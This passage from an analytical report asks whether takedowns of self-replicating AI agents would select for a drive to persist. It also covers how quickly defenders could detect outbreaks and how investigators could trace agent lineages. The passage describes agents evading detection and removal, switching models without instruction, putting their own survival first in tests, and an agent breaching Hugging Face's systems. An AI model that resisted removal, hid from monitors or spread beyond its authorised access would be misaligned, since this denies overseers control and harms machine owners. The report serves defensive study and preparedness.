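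Outsiders have even less information. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had caught and contained the attack and correctly identified the attacker as an autonomous AI agent, but did not know who was responsible. A victim would need the instructions of several copies of an agent to find out whether they had inherited different ones, and most of those copies would be on other people's machines.

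## Would takedowns favour a drive to persist, or something else?

Takedowns would favour whichever inherited traits left the most copies after removal and regrowth. A drive to persist could be one of these traits, but faster copying, a low profile or usefulness to people could help a lineage just as much. Takedowns would be most likely to favour a drive if defenders kept using methods the agents hadn't met before and the agents had time to respond.

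### The argument that removal breeds escape

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks made an influential evolutionary case for worrying about AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argues that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, so selection will act on them and the only question is how strongly. He expects the pressure to come from competition among companies and militaries, so his argument doesn't depend on anyone removing agents.

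Müller and colleagues include removal in their argument because they expect imperfect control to favour whatever escapes it. They therefore want human control over the reproduction of AI systems to be "absolute and complete", according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. That standard is stricter than necessary, because imperfect control can also end a lineage if it keeps R below 1. However, a hardier variant might appear before the lineage dies out.

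Their argument predicts resistance to takedowns, which could be a fixed trick. Selection would produce a drive only if it could redirect the problem-solving ability that agents already have. In that case a drive could plausibly appear quickly, but it wouldn't necessarily spread better than simpler traits. Hendrycks himself notes that an agent can reduce its fitness by pursuing a goal such as individual power to an extreme.

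### Breeding and going feral

In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich (2025) accept that AI development meets the minimal definition of natural selection, but compare it to domestication. People choose which systems to develop further, and they mostly choose obedient and helpful ones. Owners don't usually breed dogs that attack people, and developers retrain models that behave badly. Selection of this kind need not produce selfish AI, even in a fiercely competitive market.

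Müller and colleagues object that breeders have mostly selected animals for traits such as milk or fur, which don't affect whether people can control them, while AI developers select for intelligence, which might affect it. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry answers that chess programs have far surpassed the best human players without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves, so greater skill gives it no new way to affect the computer it runs on. An agent that writes software and manages servers could use those skills to stay running, if anything led it to do so.

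They also disagree about what happens when many people modify AI systems for their own purposes. Müller and colleagues think this looks more like ecology than husbandry, because nobody is in charge and some users will select for virality or for evading filters. Boudry still considers it breeding. He argues that thousands of farmers and dog owners produced the older crops and breeds without a central plan, and that a criminal who selects agents for evading filters is a breeder with bad aims. He is right about the cause, since an operator who tests many versions and keeps the ones that are hardest to remove is responsible for their resistance, but defenders would have to deal with that resistance either way.

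In a further exchange in the journal *PNAS* in July 2026, Müller and colleagues argued that people can judge complex AI systems only by how they behave, so tests could miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry replied in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders chose dogs by their behaviour for millennia without knowing any genetics. That is true, but unlike dogs, some AI models recognise when they are being tested.

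The other main dispute was about deception. Müller and colleagues think deceptive AI systems could gain leverage over people and eventually use it to replicate. Boudry doubts that current models deceive anyone for their own benefit, because the number of future copies of a deployed model doesn't depend on whether its deceptions succeed. In his view, genes have interests only because their own future numbers are at stake. The same would be true of self-copying agents that are repeatedly removed, so his argument is a reason to worry more about them than about ordinary chatbots.

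Boudry seems to agree. He and Friederich always made their reassurance conditional on AI systems not "going feral", meaning reproducing without human supervision. He finds it plausible that some systems will escape one day or that someone will release them, and accepts that trying to eradicate them would select for evasion. He also supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. The remaining dispute is about how soon this could happen and how bad it would be.

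He expects a long arms race in which neither side wins for good. In a comment, Boudry calls worms and viruses a decades-long natural experiment in self-propagating software, and points out that they have come nowhere near taking over the internet. This shows that defenders can keep up with human programmers. It is weaker evidence about agents that evolve, because people gave malware almost all of its important new abilities.

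### Domesticated, wild or a tool?

In Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, Boudry judges domestication by who controls reproduction, and so considers house cats only partly domesticated. Most dogs would fail this test too, because people control the reproduction of only about one in ten. In *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) argue that domestic species arose from a wider range of relationships than human control, and that earlier definitions don't reliably separate domestic populations from others.

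Agents subject to takedowns would be more like weeds than like pets or livestock, because defenders would choose which copies to remove but not which to breed from. Farmers who weeded rice fields by hand pulled up the barnyard grass they could recognise. Their choices caused a form of the grass to evolve that looks very much like rice, which was the opposite of what they wanted.

The same agents could also be an operator's tool. One way to tell is to ask whether R would stay above 1 if the operator stopped helping. If so, the population would be feral, even if someone had released it on purpose. Otherwise it would depend on its operator, however much copying the agents did themselves. Rana and Singh want measurable thresholds for distinguishing controlled breeding from open evolution, and an R of 1 without the operator's help could be one.

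A tool could become feral after its operator's arrest, but it would keep the habits its model learned in training, such as refusing some requests. A reader of Boudry's essay pointed out that feral dogs, similarly, still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than to bite them. If every copy of the tool had the same weights, takedowns couldn't remove the trained habits by selection, though they could favour copies whose instructions happened to work around them.

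### Agents made of a few text files

Some agents would be much easier to copy than others. *Personality self-replicators*, a post from early 2026, considers agents like those built with OpenClaw, a popular open-source framework. A set of text files of about 50 kilobytes distinguishes one of these agents from another. The framework is free to download and a company usually runs the model, so to replicate, the agent only has to put its files on another server and start the framework there.

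The post describes two processes that could make such agents better at spreading. Each agent tries to solve the problems it meets, and selection favours the files of the agents that spread most. According to the post, both the ability and the inclination to spread should increase, within limits set by the model. These agents could also exchange parts of their files, so a useful instruction might spread between lineages without a recent common ancestor.

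Commenters expect what biologists call r-selection, which favours rapid reproduction when there is plenty of room to grow. People would then meet clumsy replicators before effective ones, which one commenter thought was better than having no practice before the first serious case.

A calculation shows why clumsy agents might come first. Suppose a clumsy agent makes a copy every two days but lasts only eight days on average, giving it an R of 4. A careful agent makes a copy every five days but lasts 30, so its R is 6. While places to run are plentiful, the clumsy agents increase more than twice as fast. When places become scarce, the careful agents have the advantage, because they can maintain their numbers if only one in six of their attempts to copy succeeds, while the clumsy agents need one in four.

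Neither kind would last long if it lost access to its model. In early 2026, the post's author thought that only the most advanced models could sustain such an agent, so a few companies could stop most of the first wave, and put the chance of serious harm that year below 20%. But the companies' advantage has shrunk. The model that directed the spread across emulated devices in Anthropic's October tests was open-weight, so no single company could cut off every copy.

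Agents might also switch models. Collins (2026), in *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*, reports that an agent switched its underlying model without being told to. If agents in the wild could do this reliably, blocking them from a company's models would be another imperfect form of removal. It would favour agents that could use several models or whose requests looked ordinary. Companies can filter requests continuously, so this pressure could act far more often than takedowns.

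### Speed or durability?

Rare takedowns can favour fast copying even when they remove almost every copy. Suppose one variant doubles every two days and 1% of its copies survive each takedown, while another doubles every three days and 10% survive. If takedowns are rare enough, the first variant can still outgrow the second.

With a takedown every 10 days, the fast variant shrinks by about two-thirds per cycle, while the durable one stays the same size. With 30 days between takedowns and unlimited room, the fast variant multiplies about 330-fold per cycle and the durable one about 100-fold. The two grow equally when takedowns are about 20 days apart.

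Müller and colleagues' claim that imperfect control selects most strongly for escape is therefore true only when removal is severe or frequent enough. When takedowns are rare, even a small advantage in speed has a long time to build up. That advantage stops growing once the agents run out of machines, so durability would matter more in a crowded population.

How long an agent takes to copy itself also matters. In an experiment by Michael Rose, a population of fruit flies bred for 15 generations from eggs laid late in life evolved to age more slowly. *AEGIS* recreates this experiment in simulation. An agent that needs days to copy its weights is in a similar position, because a copy that doesn't last that long leaves no descendants. An agent made of small text files might reproduce within minutes of starting, so it would gain less from lasting long.

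### Staying unnoticed

Defenders can remove only the software they find. In *Darwin’s LLMs*, bturtel suggests that selection would favour escaped AI systems that use few resources and copy themselves slowly. This conflicts with the expectation that selection would favour fast, clumsy copiers, but both could be right at different stages. Fast copying helps most before defenders start searching, after which being hard to notice helps more.

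A low profile doesn't require a drive to persist. Barnyard grass has no goals, and an agent might go unnoticed simply because it does little. If defenders mostly found agents by their activity, takedowns could favour agents that took fewer actions and solved fewer problems, leaving survivors less resourceful than their ancestors. The token market similarly favoured agents that barely did their arithmetic.

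They might also be less harmful, but that isn't guaranteed. Both bturtel and Boudry cite viruses that became milder over time. But selection acts on how well a virus spreads, not on how much harm it does, according to a note in Boudry's earlier essay. Agents would evolve to be less harmful only if their harm led to their removal, or if something else that helped them spread also made them milder.

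### Being worth keeping

People might protect some agents from removal. One commenter on *Personality self-replicators* argues that honest trade makes up far more of the economy than theft and fraud, so most self-replicating agents might be ones people are glad to have. An owner could restore a useful agent after a clean-up or move it somewhere safer. Takedowns would then favour useful agents, and the population would become more domesticated.

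This is reassuring only if what is useful to an agent's supporters is also good for everyone else. A criminal may value an agent because it steals passwords. According to the post, people might also help agents replicate for money, for ideological reasons or because an agent persuaded them.

Dependence on an operator could spread for the same reason. Suppose 20 copies of a hardy version survive a takedown, and the operator then launches 1,000 copies of a more profitable version. The ability to survive has then had almost no effect on the makeup of the next population. If an operator rebuilt the population after every takedown, as Emotet's operators did after theirs, the copies could lose any resistance they had, just as Hintze's model lost facts that didn't affect its reproduction.

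Even without an operator, what helps a lineage may not help each copy in it. bturtel expects related AI systems to cooperate, as related animals do. A copy that gets deleted while helping ten identical copies spread leaves behind more copies of its instructions than one that protects only itself. Strong selection on a lineage could therefore produce agents that spread persistently but don't try to keep themselves running.

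### When a trick beats a drive

A fixed trick takes little computing time because the agent doesn't have to recognise a threat or think about it, and the trick works every time defenders do the same thing. A flexible tendency to stay running takes more computing time because the agent has to work out what to do. The agent may also mistake harmless events for threats, and the extra activity could get it noticed.

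Suppose copies with a trick have an 80% chance of surviving a familiar kind of takedown, but only a 5% chance of surviving an unfamiliar one. Flexible copies have a 40% chance in either case. Because survival multiplies from one takedown to the next, the right average is the constant rate that would leave the same number of survivors in the end:

| Share of takedowns that use an unfamiliar method | Average survival with the trick | Average survival with flexibility |
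|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 40% |
| One in four | 40% | 40% |
| Half | 20% | 40% |
| All | 5% | 40% |

When half the takedowns are of each kind, the flexible copies do better, even though the copies with the trick have a higher average survival rate (42.5%, compared with 40%). A takedown that leaves only 5% of the copies with the trick can undo their gains from several that leave 80%. After one takedown of each kind, 4% of them are left, compared with 16% of the flexible ones.

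The order of takedowns matters too. Ten familiar takedowns in a row would multiply the ratio of tricksters to flexible copies by 1,024, so the flexible ones might disappear before defenders tried anything new. A drive would therefore do best when methods varied from the start.

But varied methods don't have to favour a drive. If defenders alternate between two methods, an agent that inherits a trick for each could do better than a flexible one. Over time, the lineage could build up tricks that wouldn't help against a third method. Flexibility has a lasting advantage only when new methods keep coming and no inherited trick works against them.

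The agent also needs a chance to use its flexibility. It can look for another server if defenders take away its usual one, but if they delete it without warning, it can't respond unless it has prepared beforehand. Some agents already put their own survival first in certain tests, but nobody has tested whether this would help them survive deletion.

Defenders should still use more than one method, because relying on a single method would favour tricks that work against it. Using several at once would probably be better than using them one after another. Fewer copies of any kind would survive, and the survivors would have less chance to adapt to each method separately.

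### How long would it take?

Boudry thinks that a desire for self-preservation would need either direct programming or thousands of generations of blind selection. In a later essay, he puts the figure at millions of rounds. If agents double in number every three days and each doubling counts as a generation, a year contains about 120 generations. A thousand generations would take about eight years, and a million more than 8,000 years.

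Boudry doesn't derive those figures from any measurement, though they may be reasonable for a drive that evolution has to build from scratch. Changes that use a model's existing abilities can happen much faster. Pilgrim and colleagues' agents changed a great deal in 25 rounds because the model could already follow an instruction to check its work or keep quiet.

How far resistance to takedowns spreads also depends on how many takedowns happen. A trait that starts in 1% of copies and doubles their chance of surviving each takedown would need seven takedowns to reach a majority. At one a year, that would take seven years. If routine filtering were equally selective and happened daily, it could have the same effect in a week.

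An agent's size limits how quickly it can produce new generations. Over a connection that uploads 10 megabits a second, sending 50 kilobytes of text takes 0.04 seconds. The weights of a model with 500 billion parameters can take up a terabyte, which would take about nine days to send. Zhou and Freeman note that a worm could download its weights from a public site instead. That would avoid the slow upload but give defenders another place to look for the worm.

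Meanwhile, new models would keep replacing old ones. A lineage tied to a retired model would stop running. A lineage that switched models might keep its files but lose some of their effects, since models can respond differently to the same instructions. A better model could also immediately make old files more effective, without any selection.

Meanwhile, people would keep releasing new agents, some designed to be hard to remove. A lineage that needed seven years to evolve resistance would probably lose its machines to newer software long before then. Evolution seems more likely to matter for agents that copy themselves quickly and face some kind of removal every day than for agents that carry large weights and face an occasional takedown.

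### How each step stands

The five conditions for takedowns to produce a drive have very uneven support:

| Condition | Status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agents copy themselves, and their copies do the same | Supported in laboratories | Agents have spread for several generations on prepared machines, but there is no public report of this in the wild |
| Copies differ in ways that their own copies inherit | Supported in laboratories | Inherited notes and prompts changed how well later agents performed |
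| Removal spares some variants because of those differences | Plausible | Bacteria, weeds and digital organisms have evolved this way, but nobody has tested self-copying agents against active defenders |
| The survivors regrow | Plausible | R depends on how many places agents can find to run, which nobody has measured |
| What the survivors retain is a drive | Unsupported | No experiment or incident has produced one by selection, and several simpler traits could spread instead |

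## How early would a spreading agent have to be noticed, and by whom?

If copies of an AI agent doubled every three days, defenders would have about seven weeks between the tenth infected machine and the millionth. That is long enough for people to respond, whereas the fastest worms of the past spread too quickly. But police and security companies have often needed months or years to prepare a takedown, and no organisation is clearly responsible for spotting this kind of outbreak.

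### Seventeen doublings

A population that starts with N₀ copies and doubles every d days reaches N₀ × 2^(t/d) after t days. Growing from ten machines to a million is a 100,000-fold increase, which takes about 17 doublings whatever the value of d.

The Slammer worm, which appeared on 25 January 2003, was the fastest worm yet. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, and that more than 90% of vulnerable machines were infected within ten minutes. Infections from Code Red, a 2001 worm, doubled about every 37 minutes.

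| Spreading program | Doubling time | From 10 machines to 1,000 | From 10 machines to a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer | 8.5 seconds | 56 seconds | 2 minutes 21 seconds |
| Code Red | 37 minutes | 4 hours | 10 hours |
| AI agent, if it doubled every three days | 3 days | 20 days | 50 days |

Slammer infected at least 75,000 machines but never reached a million. After about three minutes, its own traffic was clogging the networks it spread through. Many sites began blocking it within an hour, but by then it had infected almost every machine it could. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw it exploited about six months earlier.

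The doubling time for AI agents is much less certain. Zhou and Freeman estimate "days" for an agent on household devices but have not measured it. Doubling every day would give defenders 17 days, and doubling every week would give them nearly four months. Guan and colleagues' laboratory worm spread from one machine to about 20 in a week, an average of 1.6 days per doubling, but its network had only 33 machines.

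Agents on powerful servers could spread much faster. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that Palisade Research's agent took about 50 minutes for each successful jump between countries. If every copy made another copy every 50 minutes, ten would become a million in about 14 hours. There are probably far too few suitable servers for that, but the estimate of days applies only to slow devices.

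If a population of agents doubles every three days, every ten days of delay makes it about ten times larger. The defenders who took down GameOver Zeus had studied it for two and a half years. Agents doubling every three days would run out of machines long before defenders could finish a study of that length.

### How many copies before the first report?

Slow spread also means that defenders are likely to get their first warning when there are fewer copies. Suppose each copy has the same small chance, p, of someone noticing and reporting it on any given day. The expected number of reports depends on how long all the copies together have been running. In a population that doubles every d days, it reaches one when the number of copies is about:

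N ≈ 0.69 / (p × d)

If p is 1 in 10,000 and the population doubles every three days, the first report comes when there are around 2,300 copies. That is about 24 days after there were ten copies and 26 days before there are a million. If the population grew as fast as Code Red did, the same chance of detection would produce the first report at around 270,000 copies.

However, a slow agent might also be harder to notice. Slammer overloaded networks, which led to cancelled flights and cash machine failures. An agent running quietly on TV boxes might cause no problems that their owners would report. If p, the daily chance that a given copy is reported, were 1 in a million, the first report would come at around 230,000 copies, even with a three-day doubling time.

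### Blocking a worm in time

How quickly would defenders have to react, and how many networks would have to help? Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine*, a study also from 2003, simulated the problem with a standard model of infectious disease:

di/dt = β × i × (1 − i)

Here i is the infected share of the vulnerable machines, and β is the rate at which an infected machine finds new victims while almost every vulnerable machine is still uninfected. The researchers based their settings on Code Red. They assumed 360,000 vulnerable machines among the internet's 4.3 billion addresses, with each infected machine trying ten random addresses a second. At first, each infected machine found a new victim about every 20 minutes, and the infected population doubled about every 14 minutes, which was faster than the real Code Red.

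The researchers compared two defences. Address blacklisting blocks all traffic from a machine once defenders know it is infected. Content filtering blocks any message that contains a known pattern from the worm. They wanted to keep infections below 1% of vulnerable machines after 24 hours in at least 95% of simulations. Blacklisting met this target only if defenders reacted to each infection in less than 20 minutes, while filtering met it if they reacted to the first infection in less than two hours.

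The 20-minute limit follows from the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of other machines each infected machine infects. If defenders block each infected machine in under 20 minutes, R falls below one and the worm dies out. Filtering allows more time because defenders only have to recognise the worm once to block every copy.

Faster worms left much less time. When infected machines tried 100 addresses a second, blacklisting had to start within three minutes, and filtering within 18 minutes, to keep infections to 10%. At 1,000 addresses a second, even filtering had to start within two minutes.

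All these results assume that every network takes part. The researchers then tested partial participation, using a map of the 11,582 separately run networks that made up the internet in July 2001. With a two-hour reaction time, the worm reached more than a quarter of vulnerable machines even when 75% of these networks filtered their own customers' traffic. When only the 40 best-connected internet providers filtered traffic, the worm reached less than 5% of vulnerable machines, because so much traffic passes through those providers.

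Even filtering nearly every route could fail to contain a faster worm. The 100 best-connected providers could filter 99.7% of the routes between networks with vulnerable machines, but a worm ten times as aggressive as Code Red still reached 18% of machines through the unfiltered routes.

If nothing else in the model changed, a three-day doubling time would extend the 20-minute limit to 4.3 days and the two-hour limit to about 26 days.

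### When each copy chooses its own approach

Some of the model's other assumptions would not hold for an AI agent. Filtering works better than blacklisting only because one pattern can match what every copy of the worm sends. Moore and colleagues point out that filtering would lose this advantage if every infected machine needed its own pattern. An agent that works out a new approach to each target is more like that case. Defenders would then have closer to 4 days than 26 to respond, and they would have to meet that deadline for each infected machine.

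The model also has a fixed number of vulnerable machines, all with the same flaw, but an agent may get into machines without that flaw. On the other hand, the model's worm infects a vulnerable machine as soon as it reaches one, whereas Guan and colleagues' agent failed in more than half of its attempts to take control. If agents passed useful notes to their copies, β could also rise over time.

The model leaves out repairs because 24 hours is too short for them. After Code Red appeared, it took 16 days for most machines to have the fix, and thousands still lacked it six weeks later. A population that doubles every three days would grow about 40-fold in 16 days, but repairs would begin while most vulnerable machines were still uninfected. Ordinary patching and cleaning could therefore help contain a slow agent, whereas only automatic blocking could have contained Slammer.

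Copies that are alike can also share a weakness. According to Halstead and Righetti, the 2017 worm WannaCry stopped after seven hours because it contained an accidental kill switch. Agents that all relied on one company's model would have a similar weakness.

### Perfect detection is impossible

Fred Cohen, who carried out the first academic experiments with computer viruses, proved that no program can identify every virus without error. His proof, in *Cure of Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984), supposes that such a checker exists. Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on itself and spreads only if the answer is "not a virus". The checker would be wrong about this program either way, because the program does nothing if the answer is "virus" and spreads if the answer is "not a virus". The checker therefore can't exist.

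Evans's *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* reaches the same conclusion from a theorem of Alan Turing's. If someone takes a program that infects nothing and adds an instruction at the end to infect a file, the combined program behaves like a virus only if the original one finishes. A perfect virus detector could therefore determine whether any given program will finish, and Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do that.

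These proofs rule out a detector that is right about every possible program, but not one that is right about nearly all the programs people encounter. Evans notes that a detector can catch every virus if it also raises some false alarms, and that antivirus companies have to balance false alarms against missed viruses. *A Bypass of Cohen's Impossibility Result* (Bergstra and Ponse, 2004) replaces the original question with a weaker one about the risk a program poses, which a computer can answer for a large class of program behaviours.

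Imperfect detection can stop an outbreak. In the earlier example of copies that last 30 days, R was about 7. If defenders removed 90% of new copies immediately and missed the rest, R would fall to 0.7 and the population would die out.

But if defenders missed the same 10% every time because of an inherited trait, that lineage would still have an R of 7. Cohen wrote in 1984 that programs can be written to evolve, and that viruses that were harder to detect would be more likely to survive. He thought the eventual result was unclear in all but the simplest cases.

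False alarms may be a bigger practical problem than Cohen's theorem. Suppose a test correctly flags 99% of infected devices and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean ones. Among 10 million devices, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 1,000 would be real if ten devices were infected, compared with nearly one in five if 2,300 were. The test is therefore least useful when the outbreak is small and easiest to stop.

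Defenders also have to decide what counts as suspicious. Cohen pointed out that a compiler, a program that turns source code into working software, meets his definition of a virus when it compiles a new version of itself. AI agents make this problem worse because people routinely ask them to install software, move files and start other agents. A spreading agent might do the same things on machines whose owners had not agreed to it.

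### Who could see what

The best-connected internet providers see the most traffic between networks, and Slammer showed that network operators can recognise and block a worm within an hour. Security specialists quoted by Live Science expect large transfers of model weights to stand out on a monitored company network. But home networks are rarely monitored, and providers have not always considered infected customers their responsibility. *Santa Fe city government computers knocked out by worm*, a post on a network operators' mailing list, explains that providers generally treated worms as a capacity-planning problem and couldn't fix their customers' machines. *Internet Quarantines* describes a proposal by Scott Charney of Microsoft for providers to isolate infected computers and help clean them.

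Cloud companies are in a better position to notice agents that need powerful processors. Alerts from Alibaba's cloud firewall led to the discovery of an agent mining cryptocurrency. Nolan points out that the largest models have to run in data centres, where their developers can monitor them and shut them down. But a cloud company may not know whether a customer approved what is running on a rented machine. *Proof Over Prediction*, a study by the security company Zenity, found attackers running their own AI work on other people's exposed AI systems.

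Companies that run models on their own servers can see the requests an agent sends and cut off its access, as Google did when it disabled the assets connected with PromptFlux. They can't see what an open-weight model does on someone else's computer, but they could give defenders access to a new model before releasing its weights. The median expert and the median forecaster in Halstead and Righetti's survey expected a four-month head start to reduce the risk from worms, but several respondents doubted that four months would be enough.

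Sites that host models might notice an agent that downloads its weights again for each copy. There seems to be no public case of a site identifying a spreading agent this way. The closest evidence that it could work is GitHub's removal of the Shai-Hulud worm from npm. A site would also have to distinguish the agent's downloads from ordinary downloads of a popular model, and it would have no repeated downloads to notice if the agent copied its weights along with itself.

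Device makers could notice strange behaviour across thousands of identical products and send all of them a fix. They have a better record of fixing flaws than of noticing outbreaks, and there is little public evidence that makers of cheap connected devices have detected a worm themselves. Fixes can also fail to reach machines. Microsoft's fix for the flaw that Slammer used worked, but at least 75,000 machines still didn't have it six months later, and many cheap connected devices rarely receive updates.

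### Machines that wait for an attack

A decoy machine, or honeypot, has no ordinary users, so any attempt to break into it is suspicious, which avoids much of the problem with false alarms. Researchers reconstructed Slammer's first minutes largely from traffic to an unused block of addresses at the University of Wisconsin. Slammer chose its targets at random, so the researchers could use this traffic to estimate its growth across the whole internet.

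Palisade Research built decoy servers to catch AI agents. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024) describes a system that looks for language models by sending visitors text that a model might treat as an instruction and analysing the timing of their responses. Telling agents apart from other visitors is hard because automated programs constantly search the internet for security flaws. *Hunting for AI Hackers*, an account by one of the researchers, cites reports that bots generate nearly half of all internet traffic.

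Kamlovskaya reports in *Autonomous AI hacking agents* that the decoy servers recorded more than 8 million attempted interactions in their first three months, of which eight, or about one in a million, may have come from AI agents. A stored copy from June 2026 of the project's dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, shows a total of more than 16.6 million interactions. So decoys can pick out a few likely agents from a great deal of other traffic. But a visit from an agent does not show that the agent is copying itself, because a person may have sent it.

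More decoys give an earlier warning. If there were 1,000 decoys among 10 million devices, and each copy of an agent tried one device at random every day, a copy would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting a decoy each day. That is the chance of detection in the earlier example, which led to a first report at around 2,300 copies. With 10,000 decoys, the first report would come at around 230 copies. These figures are less reliable for an agent that chooses its targets instead of trying devices at random.

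Decoys would also have to resemble the machines that agents look for. Zenity's decoys imitate AI model servers and systems that host agents. Detecting an outbreak on household devices would require decoys that look like TV boxes and routers.

### Reporting an agent that nobody owns

A spreading agent would probably look like ordinary malware to any one of these observers. Someone would have to compare reports from several of them to see that the same agent was spreading. Hugging Face, for example, cut off OpenAI's agents without knowing whose they were, six days before OpenAI noticed suspicious activity. In that time, a population doubling every three days would quadruple.

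There is no obvious place to send such reports. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, found that governments and other organisations had no common framework for analysing these risks or responding to them. AI developers did most of the monitoring, and there were no clear thresholds for triggering an emergency response. The study recommends shared criteria for detection, better tracking of computing resources and regular training exercises. It also recommends that governments consider making incident reporting mandatory.

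Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) lists California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI as already covering loss of control, but argues that policymakers still lack a shared, usable understanding of the term. The California law requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. A population of agents that doubled every three days would grow 32-fold in that time. A small open-weight model running on household devices would probably fall outside the law, and if an agent had no owner, there would be nobody to file the report.

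The most detailed recent plan, Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), starts after someone has found the problem and deliberately leaves out detection and verification. Responders first contain the AI system by cutting off what it needs to operate, such as data centres, networks or power. They must then neutralise the threat before restoring any of these, because otherwise the system could start spreading again. Cohen similarly warned in 1984 that cleaned programs could be reinfected if the computer kept running during the clean-up.

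Gruetzemacher recommends different responses to accidents and adversaries. For an accident, such as many AI systems interacting too fast for people to oversee, he wants automatic circuit-breakers like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. For an AI that intentionally undermines human control, he proposes a planned series of increasingly severe measures. He treats adversaries differently because they can adapt to each measure. An evolving population of agents might fit neither category, because it could also adapt even if no one, including the agents, intended to resist removal.

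He also defines loss of control as a situation where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. An outbreak on 2,300 TV boxes wouldn't meet that definition, but it would be much better to act then. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, from February 2026, pays more attention to early stages, setting out warning signs and levels of severity. It says loss of control will emerge gradually more often than all at once.

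The options for a late response are much worse. In another RAND paper, Vermeer examined three ways to counter a rogue AI that had already spread around the world: shutting down the global internet, disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, and releasing specialised AI tools to fight it. The first two would destroy or cut off many of the systems people were trying to protect.

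Governments would also want to know who was responsible. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Attributing the attack was a key need because it would shape the international response. If the agents had evolved, there might be no attacker to identify, and officials could lose time looking for one. They would need to examine the agents to work out whether anyone had designed the agents' behaviour.

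Even after identifying an ownerless agent, responders would need legal authority in many countries to remove it from other people's machines. The closest precedent is the abandoned PlugX worm. The FBI obtained its first warrant to delete PlugX 11 months after researchers took over the worm's control address. That case was less urgent because nothing suggested PlugX was growing quickly.

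## How could investigators tell an evolved drive from a designed one?

Investigators would have to show that the agents had changed over time, that selection had caused the change, and that the result was a drive rather than a fixed routine. They could use old samples to show change. To establish selection, they would also need to know which copies survived a takedown and why. To find out whether an agent has a drive, they would have to run it and watch what it does. At every stage they would have to rule out an operator as the cause, because an operator's update can leave much the same traces as evolution.

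### Rebuilding a family tree

Security researchers have been reconstructing malware family trees from captured samples since the 1990s. This is difficult partly because many samples are the same program in different disguises. Ul Haq, Chica and colleagues (2017), in *Malware Lineage in the Wild*, ran each sample until it had unpacked its real code in memory, then divided that code into functions, the small routines that make up a program. They counted samples with the same functions as one version, which reduced 1,354 samples of the Sytro malware family to six versions. They then linked the versions by the functions they shared, and allowed a version to have more than one parent.

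Outsiders rarely know the true history of a piece of malware, so the researchers checked their method on 631 versions of 13 open-source programs. On average, the order they reconstructed agreed with the real one 95% of the time. The most common mistake was to misplace a version by one step, and for two programs they picked the second-oldest version as the ancestor. Accuracy was only 64% for the text editor Notepad++, the one program in the test whose development had split into branches that later merged. Agents that exchange notes would also have histories that merge, so reconstructions of their histories would probably be less accurate than the 95% average.

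Amalan, Smaragdakis and Viering (2026), in *MalTree*, built a much larger tree from 103,883 samples in 538 families. Its ordering of closely related samples matched the order in which they were first reported 87.1% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. But the tree wrongly makes Bashlite a descendant of Mirai, when Bashlite is older and Mirai's developers borrowed from it. Function names are a better guide to how these botnets are related. Of 37 distinctive Mirai functions, the botnet MooBot has 14, including all the attack functions, as one would expect if someone had copied and extended Mirai's source code. Bashlite shares only functions for finding new devices and shutting down rival programs.

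### What to compare in agents

An agent's weights are the easiest part to compare. If two copies have identical weight files, any inherited difference between them must be somewhere else. If one model was made by training another further, researchers can often tell which came first. *Witness Overlap* (2026) describes a method that compares two related models with a third from the same family. The method identified the parent in over 93% of pairs of language models and found the original model in every family. Ogawa (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, uses only the probabilities that each model assigns to given texts, without needing the weights.

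Prompts and memory files are text, and researchers have already traced text that people copied by hand. In *Information Evolution in Social Networks*, Adamic, Lento and colleagues (2014) studied thousands of messages that Facebook users copied from one another, often because the message included a request to copy it. The researchers linked each altered copy to the most similar version that one of the user's friends had posted earlier. For one message about health care, 11% of copies contained a change, and many of the changes passed down to later copies.

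Facebook had nearly complete records of 460 million posts and knew who was friends with whom. Investigators of a spreading agent might have only a few hundred samples, and they would have to infer which machine had infected which. Shared text could also mislead them. *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (2026) counted over two million listings on one public site for "skills", files of instructions and code that people add to their agents. Users copy and modify these files without recording where they came from, so two agents might contain the same unusual paragraph because both took it from a public file. Investigators would need to exclude any text they could find in such collections before drawing a family tree.

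The scaffold is conventional code, so methods for analyzing malware should work on it. Agents also leave written reasoning, which malware never did. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of OpenClaw, includes the model's reasoning among the evidence investigators can recover. A log of it might show an agent deciding to change its own instructions, and when.

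### Spreading without an advantage

After showing that a trait had become more common, investigators would have to show that it had spread more than it would have without selection. They could measure that baseline in a laboratory with a neutral control, but on the internet they would have to estimate it. A coronavirus variant from 2020 shows how misleading a rapid rise can be as evidence of selection.

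The variant, 20E (EU1), appeared in Spain in early summer and made up about half of the virus samples there within a month. It then rose in many other European countries at once, reaching between 15% and 80% of samples by autumn. *Emergence and spread of a SARS-CoV-2 variant through Europe* (Hodcroft, Zuber and colleagues, 2021) found no evidence that the variant spread more easily than others. Infections were rising in Spain just as holiday travel resumed, and tourists carried the variant home. A model in which it had no advantage reproduced the timing of its rise but underestimated its cases by a factor of up to 11. The researchers attribute most of that gap to infected travellers being undercounted.

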